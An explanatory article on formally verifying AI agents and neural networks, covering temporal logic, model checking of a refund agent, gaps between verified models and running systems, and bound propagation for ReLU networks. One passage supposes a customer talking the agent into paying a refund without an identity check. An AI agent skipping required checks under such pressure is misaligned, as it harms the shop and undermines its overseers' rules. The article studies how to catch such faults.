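# Verifying AI behaviour against logical specifications, and whether the verified model is the intended one

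## What does it mean to verify an AI system against a logical specification?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a requirement. Engineers describe the system as a mathematical structure and write the requirement as a logical formula, called the specification. A proof then covers every behaviour the structure allows, including those nobody thought to try, whereas testing shows only how the system behaves on the inputs chosen. Hardware companies have used formal verification on circuits for decades. Researchers now apply it to neural networks, to learned controllers for vehicles and robots, and to language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as looking up a record or sending a payment.

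In verification, as in logic, a "model" is a mathematical structure in which a formula is true or false. Machine-learning engineers use the same word for a trained network, so a trained AI needs another name here: network, language model or agent. The distinction matters because even a valid proof about the model applies to the running agent only if the two match.

In 1977, Amir Pnueli proposed using temporal logic, a logic of change over time, to reason about programs that run without end. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and, independently, J.P. Queille and Joseph Sifakis in Grenoble turned this idea into an automatic procedure called model checking in the early 1980s, as Clarke recounts in *Model Checking*.

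### States, steps and labels

The standard model is a transition system. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) defines it by a set S of states, a set I of initial states, a relation → that fixes which steps between states are possible, a set AP of atomic propositions, and a labelling L. (The full definition also names the action behind each step.) An atomic proposition is a basic fact, such as "a refund has just gone out", and L(s) is the set of these facts that hold in state s. Where several steps lead out of a state, the model allows any of them and assigns them no probabilities. Modellers use this to represent a human user whose decisions they cannot foresee, and it works equally well for a language model.

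An agent that handles refund requests for a shop might have four states: start, identity checked, refund paid and closed. From start it may move to identity checked, or straight to closed if the customer withdraws. From identity checked it may move to refund paid, or to closed if the claim fails. Refund paid leads only to closed, and closed leads only back to itself. The fact "checked" holds in identity checked, "refund" in refund paid and "closed" in closed, and none of them holds in start.

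A path is an infinite sequence of states that begins in an initial state and follows allowed steps. The loop on closed lets every path run forever, which spares the definitions a special case. (An agent's plan is usually a finite list of actions, and for these Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, use a variant of temporal logic that gives formulas a meaning on finite sequences.) The refund agent has exactly three paths:

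- start, identity checked, refund paid, closed, closed, …
- start, identity checked, closed, closed, …
- start, closed, closed, …

### Formulas about time

Temporal logic extends "and", "or" and "not" with a few operators that describe only the order of events along a path. They can express that a car stops after the driver brakes, but not how many microseconds pass in between.

The formula X p ("next") holds at a position on a path if p holds at the following position. G p ("always") holds if p holds now and at every later position, and F p ("eventually") holds if p holds now or at some later position. "Until" takes two arguments. Write π for a path, π[i] for the part of it from position i onwards, and ⊨ for "satisfies". Then:

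π ⊨ p U q if and only if there is some j ≥ 0 such that π[j] ⊨ q, and π[i] ⊨ p for every i with 0 ≤ i < j.

The formula p U q means that q must eventually hold, and p must hold at every position before it does. Weak until, written p W q, does not require q ever to hold. It is short for (p U q) or G p. Operators can also be nested. G F p means that p holds infinitely often, and F G p means that p holds at every position from some point on.

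These operators make up linear temporal logic (LTL), and a transition system satisfies an LTL formula if all of its paths do. Computation tree logic (CTL) puts the choice of paths into the formula, with A for "on all paths" and E for "on some path". In *Turing Lecture*, Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis read A F p as "p is inevitable" and E F p as "p is possible". They give A G E F start as a useful property that no LTL formula can express. It means that from every state the system can reach, some path leads back to start. The refund agent fails it because nothing leads out of closed.

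| Formula | Meaning | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| G (refund implies X closed) | After any refund, the next state is closed | True |
| F closed | The request closes sooner or later | True |
| X checked | The identity check comes next | False: start may lead to closed |
| (not refund) U checked | A check takes place, with no refund before it | False: a withdrawn request never reaches a check |
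| (not refund) W checked | No refund comes before a check, whether or not a check takes place | True |
| E F refund | On some path the agent pays a refund | True |
| A F refund | On all paths the agent pays a refund | False |

On a single path, either a formula or its negation holds, but a whole system can fail both. The refund agent satisfies neither F refund nor its negation, because only one of its three paths contains a refund. Failing to verify a formula therefore does not verify its negation.

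### Truth in one model and validity in many

A formula φ is true in a model M, written M ⊨ φ, if the paths of M satisfy it. It is valid in a class of models if it is true in every model in the class. "G p implies p" is valid in all transition systems, since anything that always holds also holds now, so it gives no information about any particular agent. The refund rule is not valid in all transition systems, because some systems break it. It is valid in the narrower class of systems where no initial state is labelled refund and every step into a refund state comes from a checked state.

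Logicians of the early 1980s mostly asked whether a formula was satisfiable, meaning that it had at least one model. Model checking tests whether a formula is true in one given structure. Emerson and colleagues recall that this confused people at first, because it was neither satisfiability nor validity. A model checker can also test validity, however, by using the universal model that Rozier describes in *Specification*. This model allows every possible sequence of labels, so an LTL formula that holds in it holds in every transition system with the same basic facts. An engineer verifying an agent mainly needs to know whether a formula is true in one model, and the work is in getting the right model.

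### The refund rule, by hand

The shop wants no refund issued until the agent has checked the customer's identity. This rule can be written as the formula (not refund) W checked. Rules of this form are common in agent safety. For example, Dantas and colleagues cite the rule that authentication must precede data access.

With only three paths, a person can do the whole verification by hand. On the first path, the start state has no refund and the label is checked in the second state, so the refund in the third state is allowed. The second path passes for the same reason. The third path has no check, but it also has no refund, so it satisfies the "G (not refund)" half of weak until. All three paths satisfy the formula, so the agent satisfies the rule. The third path also shows why the rule needs weak until, since ordinary until would count every withdrawn request as a violation.

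Suppose the system also has a faulty step from start directly to refund paid, perhaps because a customer has talked the agent into skipping the check. The system then has a fourth path: start, refund paid, closed, closed, … The refund is paid at the second position, but neither that position nor the first is labelled "checked". This path is a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to make the formula false in the new model.

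The result depends on the labels. Suppose the modeller had also labelled the refund-paid state "checked", assuming that any customer who gets that far must have passed the check. The faulty path would then satisfy the formula, because its second state would count as checked, and the verification would fail to detect the fault it was meant to find.

### Safety and liveness

The refund rule is a safety property, which means it requires that something bad never happens. A finite initial part of a path is enough to violate such a property, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Baier and Katoen call this part a bad prefix, and in the faulty agent it is "start, refund paid". They give the similar example of a cash machine that must not pay out before the customer has entered a correct PIN. They use it to show that not every safety property is an invariant, which is a condition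 that every reachable state must meet by itself. A tool can check an invariant by visiting each reachable state once. That is not enough for the refund rule, because whether a payment is acceptable depends on what the agent did before it.

A liveness property, such as F closed, requires that something good eventually happens. No finite observation can refute F closed, since a request that has stayed open for a year may still close tomorrow. If the agent could keep asking for one more document and returning to start indefinitely, the infinite path start, start, start, … would violate F closed, but no finite part of that path would be enough to establish the violation.

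A modeller may think that path unrealistic and exclude it with a fairness assumption, here G F (not start), which means that the agent is outside start infinitely often. Baier and Katoen prove that verifying a formula under a fairness assumption amounts to verifying "assumption implies formula", so anyone who relies on the verified result also relies on the assumption. Most specifications need liveness as well as safety, because an agent that closes every request unread still satisfies the refund rule.

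### How a model checker works

A system with loops may have infinitely many paths, too many to check one at a time. The method Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper suggested in 1986 instead searches for one path that breaks the rule.

First the tool negates the formula. The negation of (not refund) W checked is

((not refund) and (not checked)) U (refund and (not checked)).

For a while neither event takes place, and then a refund arrives without a check.

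Next the tool turns the negated formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the labels along a path and accepts exactly the paths that satisfy the negated formula. For the refund rule, the automaton needs only two states, waiting and alarm. It stays in waiting as long as it reads neither "refund" nor "checked". If it reads "refund" without "checked", it moves to alarm, the accepting state, and stays there whatever follows. If it reads "checked" while waiting, it has no move and the run ends, because the path can no longer break the rule. Because paths are infinite, the tool uses a Büchi automaton, which accepts a path if some run on it passes through an accepting state infinitely often.

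The tool then combines the automaton with the agent. Each combined state pairs an agent state with an automaton state, and the two change together. For the correct agent, the only reachable pairs are (start, waiting) and (closed, waiting). The agent's move to "identity checked" produces no reachable pair because the automaton has no matching transition.

Finally, the tool searches for an accepted run. In the correct agent, no reachable pair contains alarm, so there is no such run and the rule holds. In the faulty agent, the search finds (start, waiting), (refund paid, alarm), and then (closed, alarm) repeated forever. The tool removes the automaton's state from each pair and prints the counterexample: start, refund paid, closed, closed, … If a finite system has an accepted run, it also has a loop that passes through an accepting state and can be reached from the start. The search can therefore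 finish in finite time even though paths are infinite, and the tool can always present a counterexample as a finite opening followed by a loop.

For many engineers, counterexamples are the main reason to use a model checker, and Emerson and colleagues report that some people use model checkers for nothing else. The first tool by Clarke and his students did not produce counterexamples for properties of all paths, but Michael Browne added them to its successor in 1984. Someone must still interpret the counterexample, which may reveal a fault in the design, a mistake in the model, or a formula that does not express the requirement, according to Baier and Katoen. Preparing the model and the formulas can take much longer than running the model checker. Rozier reports that in a study of an automated air traffic control design, people spent over 100 hours on this preparation, and the model checker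 ran for less than ten.

### Why the number of states explodes

For LTL, the search takes time proportional to the size of the system and exponential in the length of the formula. Formulas are usually short, so the main difficulty is often the size of the system. If n processes run side by side and each has m states, the whole system may have mⁿ states. One refund request has four states, ten simultaneous requests have 4¹⁰, or a little over a million, and a hundred have about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of bits stored, so storing the refund amount as a 32-bit number can multiply the number of states by about four billion.

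In 2008 Baier and Katoen wrote that tools that store every state separately could handle around 10⁸ to 10⁹ states. Tools that represent large sets of states with compact formulas had handled 10²⁰ states, and as many as 10⁴⁷⁶ for particular problems. A third technique, bounded model checking, looks only for counterexamples up to a certain length, so if it finds none, a longer one may still exist. Emerson and colleagues cite a bounded model checker that took 69 seconds to find a bug 37 steps deep in a circuit with 9,510 memory elements.

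The most general remedy is abstraction, which merges states that differ only in details irrelevant to the property. The refund rule does not depend on the amount, so the modeller can drop it. If the merged system keeps the relevant labels and has a counterpart for every step of the original, any property of all paths that holds in the merged system also holds in the original. The converse does not always hold, because merging can create paths that the original does not have, and a counterexample on such a path is spurious. Some tools test each counterexample against the original system, and if it is spurious, they split the merged states more finely and try again. Abstraction is almost unavoidable for language-model agents, because the agent's real state includes the whole text of the conversation, almost all of which the four-state refund model leaves out.

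### Theorem proving

Theorem proving reaches the same kind of conclusion by deduction from axioms, without a search through states. To prove the refund rule for any number of simultaneous requests, one would use induction, showing that no request starts out paid and that no step pays a request that has not passed the check. A model checker generally needs the number of requests to be fixed. Finding a proof, however, takes ingenuity. Emerson and colleagues describe the hand-made program proofs of the 1960s and after as an intellectual success that worked for small programs but did not scale to large ones, partly because a short program could need a long proof. A failed proof attempt is also less informative than a failed model check, because a model checker that refutes a formula produces a path to inspect, while an unfinished proof may mean that the theorem is false or only that nobody has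 found the right argument.

### Knowledge, ability, probability and obligation

Temporal logic is a modal logic, which means the truth of a formula at one state can depend on what holds at other states. For example, whether an "always" formula is true depends on the later states on the path. Four other kinds of property come up in work on AI systems, and each needs something a plain transition system lacks.

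To describe what an agent knows, the modeller adds a relation between states that the agent cannot tell apart. K_agent genuine ("the agent knows that the customer is genuine") is true if the customer is genuine in every state that the agent cannot tell apart from the present one. The rule G (refund implies K_agent genuine) is stricter than a rule that only genuine customers receive refunds, because an agent breaks it by refunding a genuine customer without knowing that the customer is genuine.

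Checking what a group can bring about requires a model that records which participant makes each choice. The formula ⟨⟨agent, bank⟩⟩ F closed means that the agent and the bank have a joint strategy that eventually closes the request whatever the customer does. E F closed is weaker because it requires only that the request closes on at least one path, which may depend on the customer's help.

Checking a probability bound requires a probability for each step. For example, P≥0.99 (F closed) means that the request eventually closes with probability at least 0.99. Dantas and colleagues include probabilistic computation tree logic, which can express such bounds, among the languages for agent safety properties. This logic suits a system that samples its words at random, if someone can supply the probabilities.

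To define obligation, the modeller must supply a standard of acceptable conduct by marking, for each state, the alternatives in which everyone does as they should. The formula O checked ("there ought to be a check") is true in a state if "checked" holds in all the alternatives marked for that state. O checked can be true in a state where no check has taken place, and such a state breaches the obligation.

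## How can a valid proof be about the wrong thing?

The proof that the refund agent never pays before a check covered three paths through four states. The shop's actual system is much larger. It includes a language model, the software that passes the model's requests to the bank, and a customer database, and it deals with customers who sometimes lie. Nothing in the proof shows that the four states correspond to this system. If they don't, the proof is still correct, but the shop may send money to a stranger.

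### Intended, verified and realised

People on a verification project may mean different things by "the system". The intended model is the structure the specification's writers have in mind, including how they suppose requests, checks and payments work. The verified model is the structure the verification tool analyses. The realised system is the hardware and software that run in practice, together with their surroundings. Because this system is physical, a formula is true or false of it only once someone has decided which physical facts the symbols stand for.

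A model gap is a difference between the verified model and the realised system, and a specification gap is a difference between what the formula means and what it was intended to mean. The intended model can also be wrong about the world. If nobody at the shop knows that the payment software resends failed payments, both the intended and the verified model omit the resending, so they agree with each other but not with the realised system.

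These gaps arise during ordinary engineering work. Writing about self-driving vehicles in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019), Poddey, Brade and colleagues distinguish what people have stated about a system's purpose from what they meant. Each step from rough idea to written requirement to code replaces one description with another that matches it only under certain assumptions, many of them unstated. They call the possible mismatch a deductive gap, and because of it a vehicle can pass verification against its specification and still fail at its purpose. What a model can safely leave out also depends on the design. Metal structures beside the road matter to a car that steers by radar, while heat radiation may not matter until the car has a sensor that responds to it.

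### When a proof carries over

There is a theorem about when a result moves from the model to the real thing. Suppose engineers could describe the realised system exactly, as a transition system C, and let M be the verified model. A simulation is a way of pairing states of C with states of M that meets three conditions:

- Every initial state of C has a partner among the initial states of M.
- Partners carry the same labels.
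- If c and m are partners and C can step from c to c′, then M can step from m to some partner of c′.

If such a pairing exists, every LTL formula that M satisfies is also true of C, because every path of C has a matching path in M. The first state of the C path has a partner in M by the first condition, and each later state has a partner one step further on in M by the third. These partners form a path of M with the same labels at every position. An LTL formula depends only on the labels along a path, so if it holds on all paths of M, it also holds on every path of C. The same reasoning justifies abstraction, with the original system as C and the merged one as M.

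The theorem works in one direction only, because M may have paths that C lacks. The refund model satisfies E F refund, which means that on some path the agent pays. A running agent that rejects every claim goes from start to identity checked to closed. The model can match each step, yet no customer ever gets a refund. Properties of the form "some path exists" therefore do not carry over, and neither does a mixed formula such as A G E F start, which contains an E. An engineer who needs these properties must also show that the running agent can match every step of the model.

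Paths never end by definition, so C must also always have a next step, but a program that freezes has none. The usual fix is to treat freezing as a step from a state to itself. The model then needs the same loop on start, which makes F closed false. Any proof of F closed in the original four-state model therefore relies on the assumption, among others, that the software never freezes.

In practice nobody has C. Engineers have source code, logs and test results. For the theorem to apply, this evidence would have to show that the model has all of C's steps and that the labels mean the same in the model and in C, and either condition can fail while the other holds.

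### A retry the model leaves out

Suppose the bank sometimes makes a payment and then loses the confirmation. The agent's software, built to cope with bad connections, sends the payment again. The running system therefore has a step from "refund paid" back to itself. In the verified model, "refund paid" leads only to "closed", so the third condition of simulation fails.

The model satisfied the formula G (refund implies X closed), meaning that the state after any refund is closed. The running system has the path (start, identity checked, refund paid, refund paid, closed, closed, …), on which the formula is false at the third position because a second refund follows the first and the customer is paid twice. F closed, meaning that the system eventually reaches a closed state, also fails if the bank never confirms, since the agent then keeps paying forever.

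The refund rule still holds, because the check still comes before the first payment. So a missing step can invalidate some results and not others, and adding the step and checking again shows which. The model checker finds the double payment immediately once the step is added. Until then, the model contains no double payment, so a faster computer or a longer run makes no difference.

### A label that records the wrong fact

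Even if the steps match perfectly, the database might set the field "checked" as soon as a customer submits an identity form, whoever filled it in. A fraudster could then submit a form in another person's name and collect the refund. The formula would also hold on this run, because no refund came before "checked".

The tool in effect proved (not refund) W form, where "form" means that a form has arrived. The shop wanted (not refund) W identified, where "identified" means that the shop has established who the customer is. The shop's rule follows from the proved formula if we also assume G (form implies identified). If no form ever arrives, the proved formula rules out any refund. If one does arrive, there was no refund before it, and by the assumption the customer is identified at that moment. The assumption is about customers and their documents, so nobody can establish it by studying the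 agent's code.

A labelling error that hides a violation is more dangerous than one that raises a false alarm. In the refund rule, "checked" permits a payment, so putting that label on too many states can hide a violation, while putting it on too few can only raise a false alarm. The reverse is true for "refund". If the modeller forgets that store credit is a kind of refund, the rule still holds even when the agent gives store credit to anyone.

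Software engineers worked on this problem long before language models, with machines simple enough to describe completely. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) use the example of control software for a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments. Payments and entries need not alternate, because a teacher may want to pay for a whole class at once. The software can detect a coin and a push on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier, but it cannot detect a person entering. It cannot make anyone pay either, but it can keep the barrier locked whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins.

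Deriving the zoo's requirement from the software's specification requires facts about the turnstile. Nobody can push a locked barrier, so pushes never exceed coins as long as the lock engages in time. Each entry needs its own push, so entries never exceed pushes. Together, these facts give entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins. If two children squeeze through on one push, the zoo loses a fare even though the software has met its specification.

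Zave and Jackson put this into a general form in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). Let D be the domain knowledge, meaning statements that are true of the surroundings whatever the machine does, let S be the specification of the machine, and let R be the requirement. The engineer's task is to show

D, S ⊢ R

which means that domain knowledge and specification together imply the requirement. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach it to students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. In the refund case, S is the rule about forms, R is the rule about identified customers, and D is the assumption that connects them. Zave sums up the paper by calling the environment "the only thing" that matters in requirements.

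The framework also asks for a designation of each basic term. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, following the 1997 paper, defines a designation as an informal description of what the term refers to in the environment. It has to be informal because, although a formal definition can rely on other formal definitions, the chain must end in words that a person can compare with the world. In logic, an interpretation assigns objects and relations to symbols. According to van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines*, a designation does the same with the real environment as the domain. If someone at the shop had been required to write down what "checked" refers to, this would probably have revealed the problem with the form.

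A proof of D, S ⊢ R guarantees R only if D is true. The running example in van Lamsweerde is a car that releases its own handbrake when the driver wants to start. Software cannot observe what a driver wants, so the controller releases the brake when the motor speeds up. This assumes that the motor speeds up only when the driver wants to leave. But it also speeds up when the air conditioner comes on, so a controller that meets its specification could release the brake of a car parked on a hill.

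Proofs about AI agents also depend on how symbols correspond to the world. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, considers a program that sits between an agent and its actuators and lets an action through only if it obeys a fixed set of rules. Such a program could be fairly easy to build and to verify by hand. But its rules are about input and output symbols, so if engineers change a sensor or an actuator, they must revise the rules even though the checking program has not changed. Jilk also argues that rules about actions don't guarantee outcomes, because there are strong limits on how well anyone, including the agent, can predict an action's consequences.

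### Too many models, or too few

Theorem provers work from axioms, which usually have many models, or structures in which the axioms are true. A statement follows from the axioms if it is true in all of these models. The question is then how this class of models compares with what people had in mind. The computer scientist Nicola Guarino gave an exact formulation of this question, which *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) takes up.

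In Guarino's account, a conceptualisation consists of a set of objects, a set of possible states of the world, and a set of concepts. Each concept specifies which objects it applies to in each state. For example, "customer" remains the same concept even when different people are customers. A model of the axioms is an intended model if its names refer to the right objects and there is a single possible state of the world in which all its predicates apply to exactly the right things.

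Axioms can fail to capture what was intended by allowing too many models. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller give the example of a theory about pets that includes the sentence "Nemo lives in the bucket". Everyone involved assumes that fish live in water, but no axiom requires it, so the theory has a model in which Nemo is a fish and the bucket is a waterless cage. They consider such theories normal and worry more about axioms that rule out an intended model.

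If the axioms hold in every intended model, then whatever they prove is true in those models. Unintended models that also satisfy the axioms can only reduce what is provable, since a statement that is true in every intended model may be false in an unintended one and so have no proof. But if the axioms exclude an intended model, a statement can be true in every remaining model, and so have a proof, while being false in the excluded one.

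Suppose the shop's axioms include "each request receives at most one payment" and "no payment exceeds the price of the order". A prover will derive that the shop never pays out more than its customers spent. If a retry causes a second payment for the same request, the axioms have excluded a situation that the shop faces, and the theorem is false in that situation. Without the axiom about single payments, the proof attempt would have failed, and someone would have had to ask why. Similarly, checking a property of all paths in a transition system can produce a false alarm if the model has an extra path, or a false proof if it omits a real one.

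Contradictory axioms are the extreme case, because no model satisfies them. Suppose one department writes that every refund follows a completed check, another writes that requests approved by a manager get a refund without a check, and the records show that a manager has approved a request. No model satisfies all three, so every statement follows from them. A prover can derive that the agent always checks, that it never checks, and that all customers are honest. *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (Kannan and Salado, 2025) concludes that engineers cannot meaningfully verify a system against contradictory requirements. D and S in the Zave–Jackson formula can also be contradictory, as can the hypotheses of a theorem that a language model has written. Vacuous satisfaction is a milder, related fault, in which a formula holds because the situation it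 describes never arises in the model. Producing one model of the axioms shows that they are consistent, though that model may not be an intended one.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller admit that Guarino's account is hard to apply in practice because nobody has a list of the intended models. People's ideas of what they mean are partly unspoken and change as they work on the problem, so a formaliser is chasing "a moving target". They propose comparing inferences instead. A good formalisation should validate as many as possible of the arguments that competent speakers find right, and none that they find wrong. In the shop example, one might ask the staff whether they can conclude from the value "checked" in the field that the account holder asked for the money. If they say no, that shows the label is wrong without anyone having to list the intended models.

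### What first-order axioms cannot rule out

In first-order logic, the language of many automatic provers, some unintended models remain however many axioms one adds. "For all" and "there is" range over individual things in this logic, such as states or requests, and not over sets of them. As a result, no axioms can exactly define "reachable in finitely many steps" unless they limit how long the routes can be. This matters because the typical safety claim is that no reachable state is bad.

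The argument uses the compactness theorem: if every finite selection from a collection of first-order sentences has a model, the whole collection has one. (If it had none, one could derive a contradiction from it, and a derivation is finite, so it uses only finitely many of the sentences.)

Suppose some axioms did force reach(x, y) to mean exactly "finitely many steps lead from x to y", in systems where the shortest route between two states can be as long as you like. Name two states a and b, and add the sentence reach(a, b). Then add, for every number n = 0, 1, 2, …, the sentence "no route of exactly n steps leads from a to b". Each of these is first-order. For n = 2, for example, it is

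not (there is an x such that step(a, x) and step(x, b)).

Any finite selection from this collection has a largest n. If that n is 1,000, a system in which the shortest route from a to b takes 1,001 steps is a model of the selection. By compactness, the entire collection also has a model. In that model reach(a, b) is true but no finite number of steps leads from a to b, so the axioms do not force "reach" to mean reachable in a finite number of steps.

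Logicians call such structures non-standard. The best-known ones are models of arithmetic in which the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, … come first and further numbers lie beyond all of them, in stretches such as …, b − 1, b, b + 1, …, which have no beginning or end. Four-state systems avoid this problem because "reachable in at most three steps" is easy to write down. The problem arises in systems with no fixed limit on requests, messages or rounds. Stronger logics can define reachability exactly, but they have no complete proof procedure.

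Because of these extra models, some statements that are true of the intended log cannot be proved, though anything proved is still true of it. Suppose every approval in the shop's log has to cite an earlier approval. Then there can be no approvals, because the first one would have nothing to cite. But a prover given only that the log entries are in order and that there is a first entry cannot show this, because in a non-standard log, approvals can cite one another backwards forever through …, b − 2, b − 1, b without reaching a first approval. Every such counterexample is infinite, since a finite log that contains approvals has a first one.

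Elad, Padon and Shoham (2024), in *An Infinite Needle in a Finite Haystack*, built a tool for this situation. An engineer who verifies a program by deduction usually begins with statements that are not yet strong enough to prove, and needs a counterexample to see what is missing. Existing tools could find only finite counterexamples, so they devised a finite way to describe certain infinite structures that a program can search for. They tried it on linked lists, where the infinite objects are memory cells, and on protocols that let a group of computers agree on a value, where they are numbered rounds. The tool quickly found infinite counterexamples in cases where the leading provers Z3, cvc5 and Vampire either did not finish or returned "unknown". An engineer shown the endless chain of approvals would see that the axioms lack a principle of induction, in this case that if there are any approvals,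 there is a first. Adding it rules out this chain, although by compactness other non-standard models always remain.

Unintended models can even be useful. *Finite Model Finding for Parameterized Verification* (Lisitsa, 2010) encodes a system so that if a bad state is reachable, a certain formula follows from the axioms. Simplified, the axioms are that the start state is marked and that every state reachable in one step from a marked state is also marked. If any model of these axioms leaves the bad state unmarked, then "the bad state is marked" does not follow from them, so the bad state is unreachable. The proof still holds if the model also marks many states the system never visits. A small finite model, which a standard program can search for, may therefore be enough to prove that an infinite family of systems is safe. Lisitsa shows that the method can solve every safety problem that regular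 model checking, an established technique for such families, can solve.

### Runs that end and runs that do not

The same formula can also mean different things in two tools if one interprets it over infinite paths and the other over finite ones. For example, on an infinite path, the fairness assumption G F (not start) means that the agent is outside start infinitely often.

On a finite trace, G F (not start) means something different, and is true exactly when the trace does not end in start. This is because G requires F (not start) to hold at every position, including the last, where F can only refer to that position itself. On infinite paths, F G (not start) is a much stronger condition, since it requires the agent to leave start for good, but on finite traces the two formulas are equivalent.

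An agent that keeps asking for one more document produces the infinite path start, waiting, start, waiting, … The shop's formula is (G F (not start)) implies F closed. On this path the assumption holds because the agent leaves start again and again, but the request never closes, so the formula is correctly false. If an engineer evaluates the same formula on the log, with the finite reading, the verdict changes with every new entry even though the agent keeps doing the same thing. When the log stops at "start, waiting, start", the assumption is false, so the formula is true. One entry later, the assumption is true and the request still hasn't closed, so the formula is false.

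If a run has really finished, repeating its last state forever, as the loop on the `closed` state does, makes both readings of this formula agree. This does not help with a log that stops partway through a run. The finite reading suits a plan with a last action, while a service meant to run for years needs the infinite one.

### The dispute over "correctness"

On 5 October 1960 the American missile warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. Officials did not believe the report because the equipment was new, tensions were not especially high, and Khrushchev was in New York. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that proving the program correct would not have prevented the alarm, because the program and its specification would both have relied on the same assumptions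 about the world, which did not account for the moon.

Smith drew three boxes in a row, for the computer, the model and the world. Model theory, a branch of logic, studies how descriptions and programs relate to the model. Smith argued that no theory existed of how the model relates to the world, and that simulations could not provide one because they also run inside a model. Smith wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", because a proof compares two formal descriptions, a program and a specification, and either may be wrong.

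Suppose a specification requires a program to take a number C and return two numbers A and B with A × B = C. Somebody writes the program, proves that it meets the specification, gives it 14 and gets 1 and 14. To rule out this answer, they add that neither number may be 1, but a program that returns −1 and −14 meets the new specification. Smith also imagines a contract for a refrigerator that specifies temperature, power, price and volume. Nobody would think to add that the refrigerator must not hurl objects across the kitchen, so the contract allows things that nobody wants. It also excludes a good refrigerator whose owner has left a toaster running inside, so it has both of the faults Guarino describes.

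Smith thought proofs were useful because writing one forces people to spell out their model, which brings many bugs to light. But people mostly accept programs because they have worked well in service for some time, and Smith thought a proof could add to that experience but never replace it. One part of his argument is out of date, since verification reached programs of a few hundred lines in 1985 and now handles far longer ones. But a program of any length can still be verified against a model that leaves out something important, as the missile warning system's model left out the moon.

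The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988), arguing that no deduction can settle what a physical machine will do. He distinguished an algorithm, a logical structure that people can prove things about, from a program, a causal model of that structure that makes a physical machine do things. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". Computer scientists replied angrily that nobody in the field had promised certainty about hardware, and that Fetzer was attacking a straw man. Fetzer answered that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

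That concession leaves less to dispute than the tone of the exchange suggests. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge is also doing applied mathematics, with a model of steel that somebody has to test against real steel. *Program verification* establishes that every guarantee about a running machine is conditional, but it gives no reason to think that the conditions usually fail, and simulation lets us state them fairly precisely. Smith's worry seems more serious in practice, because a processor that executes its instructions faultlessly doesn't help if the model leaves out the moon. The software-safety engineer Nancy Leveson attributes "virtually all accidents involving software" to unsafe requirements, in a column quoted by egdaylight, a blogger on the history of computing.

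egdaylight also suggests a modest way to live with this, which is to build several different models of the same program. For the refund agent, one model might follow the customer's request from start to closed, and another might follow the messages between the shop and the bank. The retry is easy to overlook in the first and hard to miss in the second.

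## What can be proved about a neural network itself?

The shop's engineers had to decide what their four-state model should include. A trained neural network, by contrast, is already a mathematical object: a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for turning an input into an output. Engineers can give all of it to a verifier. But they rarely have a formula for what the network is supposed to do, and most proofs assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, which the computer running the network doesn't use.

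### The standard query

A network with n inputs and m outputs computes a function f from ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ. It produces its output in a single pass, so the specification needs no temporal operators. (A network that steers a vehicle runs again and again, and proofs about the vehicle need further methods.) Most verifiers answer queries of one form. Given a region D of inputs, a list of coefficients c and a threshold d, they ask whether

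for every x in D, c · f(x) ≥ d.

The expression c · f(x) is a weighted sum of the outputs, so the condition on the output is linear. D is usually a box, which sets a lowest and a highest value for each input. The verifier searches for a counterexample, an x in D with c · f(x) < d. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or returns "unknown". A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved, and a complete one proves every true property if it has enough time.

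The most common query concerns local robustness, which Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) define formally in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A classifier computes a score f_i(x) for each class i and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose the network puts an image x* in class k, and let D be the set of images whose pixel values are all within ε of those in x*. The network is robust around x* if f_k(x) − f_i(x) ≥ 0 for every x in D and every other class i.

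### A network with two units

Many of the networks that people verify consist largely of ReLU units ("rectified linear units"). Such a unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number t, and outputs max(0, t). Consider a network with two of these units and two inputs a and b, each between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b).

Suppose the specification is y ≥ −0.5. Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. Since a + b is between 0 and 2, so is ReLU(a + b). Since a − b is between −1 and 1, ReLU(a − b) is between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but don't prove that y ≥ −0.5. The lower bound is loose because y = −1 would require both a + b = 0 and a − b = 1, which no inputs in the box satisfy.

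A better method keeps the formulas. The sum a + b is never negative here, so the first unit simply outputs a + b. The second unit may be on or off. Write t for a − b and z for ReLU(t), and add a switch s that must be 0 or 1. Four linear inequalities then describe the unit exactly:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ t, z ≤ s, z ≤ t + 1 − s.

If s = 1, they force z = t with t ≥ 0. If s = 0, they force z = 0 with t ≤ 0. (The 1 in the last inequality comes from the range of t.) Programs for mixed-integer linear optimisation accept problems in this form, but the switches make them hard to solve. Suppose we drop the requirement that s be a whole number and let it take any value from 0 to 1. Adding the last two inequalities gives 2z ≤ t + 1, so z ≤ (a − b + 1)/2, and therefore

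y ≥ (a + b) − (a − b + 1)/2 = (a + 3b − 1)/2 ≥ −0.5.

This proves the specification with a margin of zero. Linear bound propagation applies the same approach to large networks. It bounds each undecided unit with one straight line above and one below, then traces the resulting formulas back to the inputs.

If the specification were y ≥ −0.1, this bound would be too weak, although the specification is true. The verifier can then split the problem on the sign of a − b:

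- If a ≥ b, the second unit outputs a − b, so y = (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b, which is between 0 and 2.
- If a < b, the second unit outputs 0, so y = a + b, which is also between 0 and 2.

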